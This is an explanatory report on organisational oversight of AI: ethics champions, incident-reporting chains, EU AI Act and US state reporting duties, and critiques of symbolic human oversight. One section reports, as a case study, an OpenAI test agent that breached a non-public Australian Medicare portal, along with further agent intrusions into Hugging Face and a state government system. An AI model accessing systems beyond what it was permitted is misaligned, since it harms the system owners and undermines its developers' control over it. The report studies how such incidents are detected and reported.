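Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, examined how far this kind of work changes products by interviewing 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, five of them as contractors or volunteers. The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem takes a product team little effort, but fixing it can delay a release. At one company the ethics team got a fairness measure into the platform for comparing versions of a product, but a participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, another participant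 joined a major project three months before launch and summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Ethics staff got further when they could point to a regulation, a crisis or a fault that users would notice. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a narrow version of ethics that does little about other problems. At the hospital, the nurse could probably get a booking fault fixed if it annoyed every patient. She would find it harder to win an argument about the patients of one practice that writes tersely, because they don't know that the tool has marked their letters wrongly and so don't complain.

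Formal procedures helped to some extent. Several teams introduced optional pre-release reviews, chased people to attend, and later persuaded leaders to make them compulsory. Many interviewees did not want the final say, though. They thought their job was to supply good analysis to product managers, who had to weigh it against cost and usefulness. A reasonable argument for this is that somebody has to make the trade-off, and an adviser may not know enough about the rest of the business.

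These interviewees worked at technology companies, and most of their difficulties concerned changing a product. The hospital didn't build its tool, so the nurse has even less influence over the design. But much of what she wants is for her colleagues to use it differently. Reading page two takes a clinician a few more seconds per letter and doesn't delay a product launch.

### Few experiments

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found signs of progress. Early studies tended to describe individual advocates who improvised, while later ones more often described dedicated posts, established fairness tests and routine documentation. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI less priority than other development work.

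Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn where a champion's work gets stuck and what she thinks would help, but they can't show whether her team makes fewer harmful mistakes than it would without her. An organisation that appoints champions probably also spends more on training, and a team that asks for one may already have been careful. To separate these effects from the champion's, a group of hospitals could assign champions to half of its clinics at random and compare the errors that reach patients in each half.

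The review found only two experiments on any aspect of responsible AI in industry, so there has been very little testing of anything like that. Companies that claim their champions reduce harm are therefore probably relying on impressions, as are critics who claim that champions achieve nothing. The review also leaves out studies confined to the public sector, so it is a weaker guide to hospitals and town councils than to software companies.

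Deng and colleagues recommend that organisations give people explicit responsibility for responsible AI, with dedicated staff, authority to make decisions and routes for escalation, so that the work does not depend on goodwill. They also report that practitioners learn much on the job from mentors and peers. A network of champions could support that learning even if its members had no authority to make decisions.

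### Champions in hospitals and in software security

Medical researchers have tested a similar idea much more thoroughly. The Cochrane review *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) examined 24 randomised studies in which respected clinicians encouraged their colleagues to follow evidence-based practice. Compliance with the recommended practice rose by a median of 10.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3.5 and 14.6. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result, but they could not tell whether patients' health improved.

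An effect of that size would help the invented hospital a little. Suppose the clue to every wrong mark is on the second page, clinicians who read that page always notice the clue, and the nurse gets them to read it for 71% of letters instead of 60%. They would then catch about two more of the week's 20 errors, or a little over 100 more a year. The benefit would be smaller if they also started changing more of the correct marks.

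The nurse will probably achieve less than that. An opinion leader in these trials could usually tell colleagues exactly what to do, because research supported a specific treatment. Champions often ask for something vaguer, such as more scepticism towards a tool that is right 49 times out of 50. In many of the trials, researchers also found opinion leaders by asking clinicians whose advice they valued, whereas managers nominate the champions at Microsoft and approve them at GitLab. A champion may also have to tell her manager that a system he chose is failing, which an opinion leader recommending a better treatment doesn't usually have to do.

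The hospital can change two of these differences. It could let the clinicians choose their own champion, and it could ask her to promote one specific habit at a time.

Software companies have placed security champions in development teams for years, but evidence on them is limited. The Building Security In Maturity Model, an industry survey of software security practices, has reported higher scores for firms with champions. But the scores count security activities, including recruiting champions, so a higher score doesn't show that attackers find fewer vulnerabilities.

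Ahlawat and colleagues summarise research in which security and privacy champions were early adopters who tried new practices with their teams. People working in security and privacy achieved some small or one-off changes but struggled to alter how product teams made decisions. Privacy professionals in business units had similar trouble.

*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) argues that companies look for champions who will represent the security policy to employees, when they also need somebody to tell the security team where its policy gets in the way of the work. The hospital could make the same mistake by having the nurse pass on the central team's rules without asking her which ones the clinicians can't follow.

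Security champions can get feedback faster than the nurse can. A developer who fixes a known flaw can often run a test to confirm that it is gone, while the nurse may wait months to learn whether a patient whose letter worried her was seriously ill.

### Early warning without authority

The central AI team could study the outpatient department's figures for a month without learning that clinicians skip the second page late in the afternoon. The nurse knows because she works the same shifts, and the clinicians tell her because she isn't there to inspect them. This combination of local knowledge and trust is the best reason to have champions. Stanford's researchers also found that influence at LVMH depended on local champions. Hearing about a faulty update a month early is worth a few hours of a nurse's time each week.

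A sceptic could answer that the hospital's real problem is finding someone who will act. If the head of outpatients has strong reasons not to listen, the nurse's warning only prevents him from saying he didn't know. And when the clinic is short of staff, it is likely to cut her hours as champion first. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues worked at a company that had laid off a high-level ethics employee and then informally asked this person to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

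Having a champion may also make everyone else less careful. In Ali and colleagues' study, some product teams tried to hand all the ethics work to the ethics staff, even where only the product team had the expertise on the model. At the hospital, a clinician who used to phone the head of outpatients about an odd batch of letters might now leave it for the nurse to notice. If ten clinicians each reported one such problem a month and all of them stopped, the nurse would have to find ten a month herself to make up for it.

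These objections are much weaker where the owner is willing to act and the champion can bypass him when he isn't. A hospital that meets both conditions would probably gain from appointing a champion. A hospital that can set up only one thing this year should create the route past the owner before appointing a champion, because every clinician could use that route.

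## Reporting AI incidents inside the organisation and to authorities

A reporting channel that bypasses the business-unit owner helps only if people use it. At the hypothetical hospital, a clinician first has to decide that what she has seen is worth reporting, and that depends partly on how the hospital defines an incident.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. In a near miss, the system could have contributed to harm but did not, because a reviewer caught the mistake or by luck. A hazard is a fault or circumstance that could lead to harm, whether or not it has affected anyone yet. For example, a scanner that passes only the first page of each letter to an AI tool is a hazard from the day somebody installs it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI policies borrow, uses "AI hazard" for any potentially harmful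 event, so its term includes near misses.

The EU AI Act attaches reporting duties only to a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
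- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives examples of incidents and malfunctions, such as misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. By that standard, the hospital's tool produces 20 incidents or malfunctions a week, although most of them would be hazards under the OECD's definition. The hospital needs to choose one definition for its forms, or its figures will be impossible to compare with anyone else's.

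Four cases from the referral clinic show where the lines fall.

| Case | Ordinary term | A "serious incident" under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marks a cancer letter as routine, and the clinician changes it to urgent | Near miss | No, because nobody came to harm |
| The clinician leaves the same mark alone, and the patient waits seven months and then needs surgery that earlier treatment would have avoided | Incident | Probably yes |
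| The tool marks too many letters from one terse practice as routine, but nobody knows of a patient who has suffered | Hazard | Not yet |
| The tool correctly marks a letter as urgent, the clinician changes it to routine, and the patient suffers | An ordinary patient-safety incident | Probably not |

The question in the second case is whether the malfunction caused the harm. The Commission's draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred in the same form without it. The patient was already ill with cancer, but the delay led to the surgery. The draft also excludes harm that results from unexpected user errors. The clinician's failure to correct the mark does not look like such an error, though a provider might argue that it was. One of the draft's own examples is a system that wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition. A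 tired clinician agreeing with a tool is also hardly unexpected, because Article 14 requires providers to design for that tendency.

The third case could become serious even if nobody fell ill. If most of the practice's patients belonged to one ethnic group, the pattern might infringe their right to equal treatment. The draft would limit reporting to infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, and 40 letters a week from one practice may not be enough to qualify. The draft's reason for this narrow reading is that authorities would otherwise receive reports they had no need to act on.

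In the fourth case the tool worked correctly, but the hospital should still want a report, because a clinician who changes correct marks may have stopped trusting the tool after a run of incorrect ones. A form that asked staff to establish the cause before reporting would miss cases like this. It would be better to let staff describe what happened and have someone with more time classify it.

### Five steps from a failure to a change

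Suppose the tool makes 100 errors that matter, and nobody catches them at review. One of these errors will lead to a change only if somebody notices that a patient waited too long, and somebody connects the wait with the tool's mark and reports it. The report must then reach a person who can change the tool or the surrounding work, and that person must act.

The rates below are invented. Each is conditional on the step before, so the 60% in the second row means 60% of the failures that somebody noticed.

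| Step | At the hospital | Rate | Failures left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A doctor sees that the patient should have come months ago | 50% | 50 |
| Recognised as an AI problem | She finds out that the tool had marked the letter as routine | 60% | 30 |
| Reported | She fills in the form | 50% | 15 |
| Escalated | The report reaches someone with the power to change something | 70% | 10.5 |
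| Acted on | That person changes the tool, the workload or the rules | 60% | 6.3 |

None of these rates is terrible, but multiplying them (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) gives 0.063, so only about 6 failures in 100 lead to a change. The head of outpatients could honestly call his record good, because he sees only the ten or so reports that reach him and acts on six of them.

Because the rates multiply, improving any one of them raises the result in proportion. If clinicians reported every AI problem they recognised, the number of changes would double to nearly 13. If the hospital raised all five rates to 90%, the number would be 59, so even in a very good system two failures in five would lead to no change. The rates also affect each other. Twice as many reports might overwhelm the person who reads them, who would then act on a smaller share.

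A repeated fault has more than one chance of being noticed. If the same fault affects twelve patients and each case has an independent 6.3% chance of leading to a change, the chance that at least one does is about 54%. But the cases are rarely independent. If the patient's record doesn't show the tool's mark, none of the twelve doctors can connect the delay with the tool, and the other eleven cases barely raise the chance of a change.

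### How much harm hospital systems capture

Hospitals have run incident reporting systems for decades, and US investigators have measured how much those systems miss, though for medical care in general rather than AI. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) first looked for harm and then asked the hospitals what they knew. Nurses and medical coders screened the records of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, and physicians examined the doubtful cases. They found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, and the hospitals answered questions about 293 of them.

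All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. Those systems had captured 40 of the 293 events (14%), and only 2 of the 18 that had led to death or permanent disability. Some hospitals may have failed to find or hand over old reports, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

The HHS inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed counts.

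| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events covered by hospitals' answers | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 253 (86%) | 49%, with another 16% unclear |
| Investigated | 28 of the 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 of the 40 | 11 of the 48 |
| Share of all harm events that led to a change | 1.7% | Roughly 8%, if the 48 were typical |

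Hospitals may have improved, but the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. HHS OIG says the later count includes other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. The later "changes" also include staff training and closer monitoring, while the earlier ones were policy changes.

Not every harm should lead to a change. In the same work, the inspector general judged that better care would have prevented 43% of the harm, so a hospital might reasonably change nothing in response to the rest. But the hospital has to know about a harm before it can decide that the harm was unavoidable.

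### Errors that look like ordinary mistakes

In the 2012 study, administrators said that 62% of all events went unreported because staff did not see them as something to report. Often staff could see no error, the harm was a known side effect, or the event was so common that nobody remarked on it. In 5% of all events, the symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home. Another 25% of all events went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. Administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

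AI errors have most of these features. Once a clinician accepts a wrong mark, the record shows it as the clinician's decision. The patient turns up seven months later in a different department, where the doctor sees "routine" on the file and blames a long queue or a busy colleague. Clinic staff also soon come to see the tool's 20 errors a week as normal.

The study's data on falls suggest that underreporting could be partly remedied by telling staff clearly which events to report. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 harms from catheters. Hospitals trained people to report falls, and falls are easy to recognise. None of the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event kept a list of events that staff must report. The inspector general recommended that two federal agencies draw up a list of potentially reportable events, and thirteen years later recommended that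 they agree on common definitions of harm. The agencies accepted both recommendations, but the inspector general's tracker still lists the second as unimplemented.

The invented hospital could write a short list for its own tool in an afternoon:

- a letter that the tool read only in part;
- three or more corrected marks from one practice in a week;
- a complaint about waiting from a patient whose letter the tool had marked as routine;
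- any case in which a clinician found that she could not make her override take effect.

Asking for a report on every override would be a mistake, because the log already records them. The clinicians in the earlier example changed 61 marks a week, so at five minutes a form they would spend about five hours a week on reports.

The hospital can also look for failures that nobody will report. It could keep the tool's original mark in each patient's file and, every month, look up the marks of everyone newly diagnosed with cancer. The 2025 figures support this approach, since hospitals most often found the events they captured by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Searching the files also avoids asking a clinician to report her own part in a failure.

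### Fear of blame, and what aviation did about it

A clinician who reports a wrong mark that she approved is reporting her own mistake. This is a particular weakness of human review, because the person who can best explain the error is often the one who approved it. Fear of blame is not among the reasons that administrators gave the inspector general, but a nurse who feared blame would probably not tell her administrator.

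US aviation has dealt with the problem since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots had little reason to confess to the body that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began to run the scheme, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

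Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report incidents to NASA. Analysts with aviation experience read each report and may phone the sender for details, which is possible because the scheme is confidential but not anonymous. They then remove everything that could identify the sender and enter the report in a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it.

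Reporters also get limited protection. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record a finding. However, it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person sent a report within ten days and meets certain conditions. These include that the violation was inadvertent and that the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

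The hospital could copy much of this for near misses. A clinician who reported within ten days that she had nearly let a cancer letter through would face no disciplinary action, unless she had ignored the letter deliberately. Cases in which a patient came to harm would go through the hospital's normal investigation, as accidents do in aviation. The hospital could not promise to protect her from a patient's lawsuit or from questions by the body that licenses doctors, because it controls neither.

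The promise does protect a few careless staff, as some managers will object, but without the report the hospital would usually not have known about the carelessness. A better objection is that reports make poor statistics. People choose whether to send them, so NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators told the inspector general that when reports of an event go up, they can't easily tell whether the event has become more common or staff have become better at reporting it.

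### When the owner receives the reports

In many organisations, a report about an AI system would naturally go to the manager who owns it. At the hospital that is the head of outpatients, who has his own reasons to keep the referral tool running. He may be right each time he closes a report with "clinician error, reminded to take care", but nobody else would see if he had closed thirty reports that way.

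Problems can stay inside one unit, as they could at LVMH. Hospitals have had the same difficulty without any AI. In the 2012 study, the staff responsible for patient safety could not access information on one in four reported events.

Aviation solved this by having a third party, NASA, receive the reports. The hospital is too small to set up an equivalent body, but its form could send each report to the central AI team and the patient-safety office at the same time as the head of outpatients. He could still act within the hour, which is the advantage of telling him, but he could not close the report alone.

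Hospitals could also pool their reports. If a fault turns up once a year in each of 30 hospitals that use the same tool, each will probably treat it as a fluke. Together they would see it two or three times a month. The United States has a legal framework for this in medicine generally, under which outside bodies called patient safety organisations collect hospitals' reports and analyse them together. Their standard forms cover near misses as well as harm. A provider could also pool its customers' reports, but they would be about its own product.

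### Duties to tell the provider and the authorities

Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products on sale). The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the draft treats it as unreachable, and the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

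*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report an incident to the authority as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if a person has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable", so a deployer that waited two weeks to tell the provider might use up almost all of the 15 days.

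The provider then has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. An engineer can still repair a dangerous fault the same day, as long as somebody informs the authority first. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

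These rules would cover much less of the hospital's tool than they seem to, because for medical devices Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. The case of the patient who needed surgery would fall under the EU's separate rules on medical devices, which have their own reporting duties for manufacturers. Discrimination against one practice's patients would come under Article 73 if it were serious enough. The rules would be simpler for a company that used a hiring tool, because one of the draft's clear examples of a reportable case is a tool that rejects candidates for their ethnicity.

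The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing the guidance. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation in late September that ran until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation, and at the end of May 2026 its website offered only the draft. Several of the draft's lists end in empty brackets, including the one on when a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable. The 24-hour period remains a proposal until a final text replaces the draft.

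The reporting duties no longer begin on the same date. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists the exceptions. These include the part of the Act that contains Article 26, so the deployer's duty to report starts later, with the rest of that article. Article 73 is not among the exceptions, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) accordingly records the serious-incident duties as in force since 2 August.

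Yet Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and nearly all the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply, but a regulator could reply that lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act by name but not Article 73. The wording supports either reading, so a cautious provider would report. However, the provider might never hear of the incident, because for now the AI Act does not oblige its customers to tell it. A hospital and its supplier can include that obligation in their contract.

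According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, providers whose high-risk systems fall under the exclusive competence of the EU's AI Office must report incidents to that office instead.

Organisations don't always report incidents, even when the law requires it. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 94 harm events that hospitals already knew about. The hospitals were required to report 15 of them to federal or state authorities, and had reported 5 of those.

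### California and New York

Two American state laws require reports from the companies that develop the most powerful models, but neither applies to an organisation that only uses one. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is aimed at the largest of these companies.

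| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer, to the provider and then the authority | "Immediately" (24 hours in the draft guidance) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider, to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026, on the face of the text |
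| SB 53 | Frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four kinds. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over the model, but each counts only if somebody is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law reserves for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in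 a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A tool that misdirected every urgent patient in one hospital for a month would probably not qualify.

The law does address fear of blame by protecting employees who work on such risks if they report a danger, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and regularly pass the reports to its officers and directors. A hospital could adopt the monthly updates at no cost, and nurses would have more reason to report again if they heard what happened to their last report.

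### An OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal

One case from 2026 shows how long each step can take. In June, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The government described the portal as non-sensitive. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patients' records.

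The agent's user was also its developer, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not chosen to use the agent, so the case does not test a deployer's oversight. But the failure had to go through much the same steps as a wrong mark at the hospital, and government emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament document the later steps. The dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on those documents.

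| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
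| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Detection took longest. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach in June. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then searched its records of past runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare case. It might not have looked without the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia had not noticed anything either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

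OpenAI then waited 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Waiting has some merit because a vague warning can lead an agency's staff to search the wrong system for a week. But the agency could have taken the portal offline with very little information, and it had none until September. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report.

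The email went at 2.42 in the morning to a Services Australia address that collects security tips from the public. The agency's security team found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff saw a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The invented hospital could face a similar delay if its supplier sends a warning about the referral tool to a general address that someone checks only on weekdays. The hospital should give the supplier the name and phone number of a specific person and of whoever covers for her.

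Government staff treated the breach as a computer-security problem. They checked whether the weakness was real, rated its impact as low, told the national signals intelligence agency and closed the portal. Those were sensible steps for a security team, and the rating seems to have been fair. But the breach was also an AI incident, because an agent had gone beyond what its makers intended, and nobody had told the AI Safety Institute. On 19 September someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had done so. The agency's security chief answered that it had not, because staff had first worked on verifying and fixing the weakness. Recognition, the second step of the chain, partly failed even though staff knew from the first line of the email that a model was involved.

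The day before, a member of the minister's staff had noticed that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents and asked whether this one would be among them. The security chief said he would seek an agreement that neither side would publish without the other. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September.

Probably none of the laws above would have required OpenAI to report this. Nobody was killed or injured, and the portal was not critical infrastructure that had permanently broken down. SB 53's deception clause covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this model got past somebody else's restrictions. If a 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to write by 27 August instead of 10 September. No such limit would have shortened the 54 days before detection, because all of these deadlines run from when somebody becomes aware of the incident. Time to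 detection therefore needs to be measured separately.

The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told an inquiry hearing that it would welcome this. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. To detect incidents sooner, Kwon said, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. In the week before the hearing, an agent broke into a New South Wales government system, and OpenAI notified the state government within 48 hours.

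## The argument that these structures give only the appearance of control

A hospital can appoint a reviewer, an owner and a champion, open a reporting channel, and still control its referral tool no better than before. Critics of human oversight expect this to be the usual result. Their argument has three premises:

1. The people who oversee an AI system can't reliably detect or correct its errors.
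2. Their organisations don't give them the power, time or incentive to act.
3. Their presence still makes the system acceptable, and moves blame onto them when it fails.

The hospital would lack control if the reviewer either detected errors poorly or had no power to act on them. The claim about acceptance and blame also implies that the arrangement does harm, because without the reassurance of a reviewer, the hospital might have tested the tool more thoroughly or not bought it.

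### Green's survey of 41 policies

The fullest version of the argument concerns governments. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

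Green thinks none of these approaches protects people much. A restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't affect the many public systems in which an official already makes the final decision, and an agency can avoid it by adding someone who approves everything. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards, but then people who have already been harmed by a decision must request the review themselves, and they may not know they have the right.

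Green argues that discretion fails because officials use it badly. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the policies precisely defined "meaningful" involvement, although the UK regulator's draft guidance has since listed what it requires. Green doubts that the usual elements of such involvement help. Explanations, for example, can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

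Green then argues that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The judges had to keep their discretion and see a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

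Green's reply works better against that reasoning than against the court's general rule, which let a score inform a sentence but not determine it. A score that tips a close case could fit that rule. However, Green also cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than they otherwise would, apparently without noticing. A judge may therefore be unable to limit the score to a minor role.

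### How far the evidence on detection goes

Green describes how he gathered the policies but not how he chose the experiments, and some evidence suggests that human reviewers can catch errors. He mentions that staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, but counters this with a study in which wrong advice made experts less accurate.

Much of the research Green relies on tests whether people improve on the algorithm. An agency whose officials now decide unaided needs to know whether using an algorithm would lead to better decisions than they make now. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they are bad at judging when to ignore it.

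It can also be hard to tell whether an override was a mistake. A judge who detains a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation may know about a threat to a witness that the score leaves out. That explanation is less convincing when judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

Green calls it an open empirical question how good human oversight could become, and names some promising methods, such as having people decide before they see the advice, though the trial with heart sounds found no overall benefit from that. The hotline study refutes the claim that reviewers can never catch a system's errors. But the detection experiments support putting the burden of proof on the organisation, so the hospital should assume that its clinicians miss most of the tool's errors until it has evidence that they don't.

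### Symbolic compliance

Even a clinician who can spot the errors needs time and backing. Sociologists have long studied why organisations create posts without providing these. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A school with the expected offices and procedures looks legitimate, which brings it money and goodwill. When these structures interfere with the work, the organisation "decouples" the two. It keeps the structures on paper while staff carry on as before, and avoids checking closely whether practice matches them.

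These structures can give a false appearance of control even when everyone is honest. At the hypothetical hospital, the board may assume that the head of outpatients would know if clinicians had stopped reading the letters. He may assume that the clinicians would tell him, and each clinician may assume that somebody tested the tool before the hospital bought it.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed this idea in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). She argued that American employers responded to vague laws against discrimination by setting up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which were visible signs of compliance that managers could shape to suit the business. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance,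 often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them.

Symbolic compliance occurs when formal structures satisfy a rule without changing the work they are meant to govern. The AI Act leaves room for it because companies help write the technical standards, and providers that follow those standards are presumed to comply.

A symbolic post can still gain substance. Edelman herself noted that the staff of equal-opportunity offices could come to push for the law's aims inside the company. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Managerial diversity increased most broadly where employers had made particular people responsible for it, through dedicated staff, a committee or a plan with targets. Diversity training did little by itself and worked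 better where somebody had that responsibility. The study was observational, so employers who cared more about diversity may also have appointed more people. Still, it suggests that a post is more likely to matter if its holder answers for a measured result, such as the number of wrong marks that reach patients.

### The privacy precedent

Corporate privacy is the closest precedent for AI oversight. The law was vague, the privacy roles were new, and much of the job was persuading product teams to change their plans. Researchers who studied corporate privacy came to opposite conclusions.

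For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. They extended the work to Europe in a 2015 book. In the United States and Germany, they found senior officers who had access to top management and a say in strategy. These officers' staff worked inside business units and could raise privacy problems while a product was still being designed. In France and Spain, privacy work focused more on meeting the regulator's formal requirements.

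For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman also interviewed engineers and designers, and found that the privacy officers' commitments seldom reached them. Engineers often thought of privacy as little more than data security or a notice to users, and settled many questions on their own. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he drew on Edelman's work to argue that companies were producing policies, assessments and audit records that looked like compliance while they went on collecting data much as before.

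Several things could explain the difference:

- Bamberger and Mulligan mostly asked the people who ran privacy programmes, and Waldman also asked the people whom those programmes were meant to influence.
- Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading companies, which were probably better than average.
- The American officers credited outside pressure, including a regulator with broad and unpredictable powers, and laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches.
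- Privacy staff who sat with a product team early could change a design, while staff in a separate legal department often saw it too late.

The findings probably differ largely because the interviewees did. Both could be true of the same company, since a privacy officer might have influence with the board while engineers had never met her staff. Neither side measured whether customers suffered fewer privacy harms, so even the favourable finding is only about influence inside the company.

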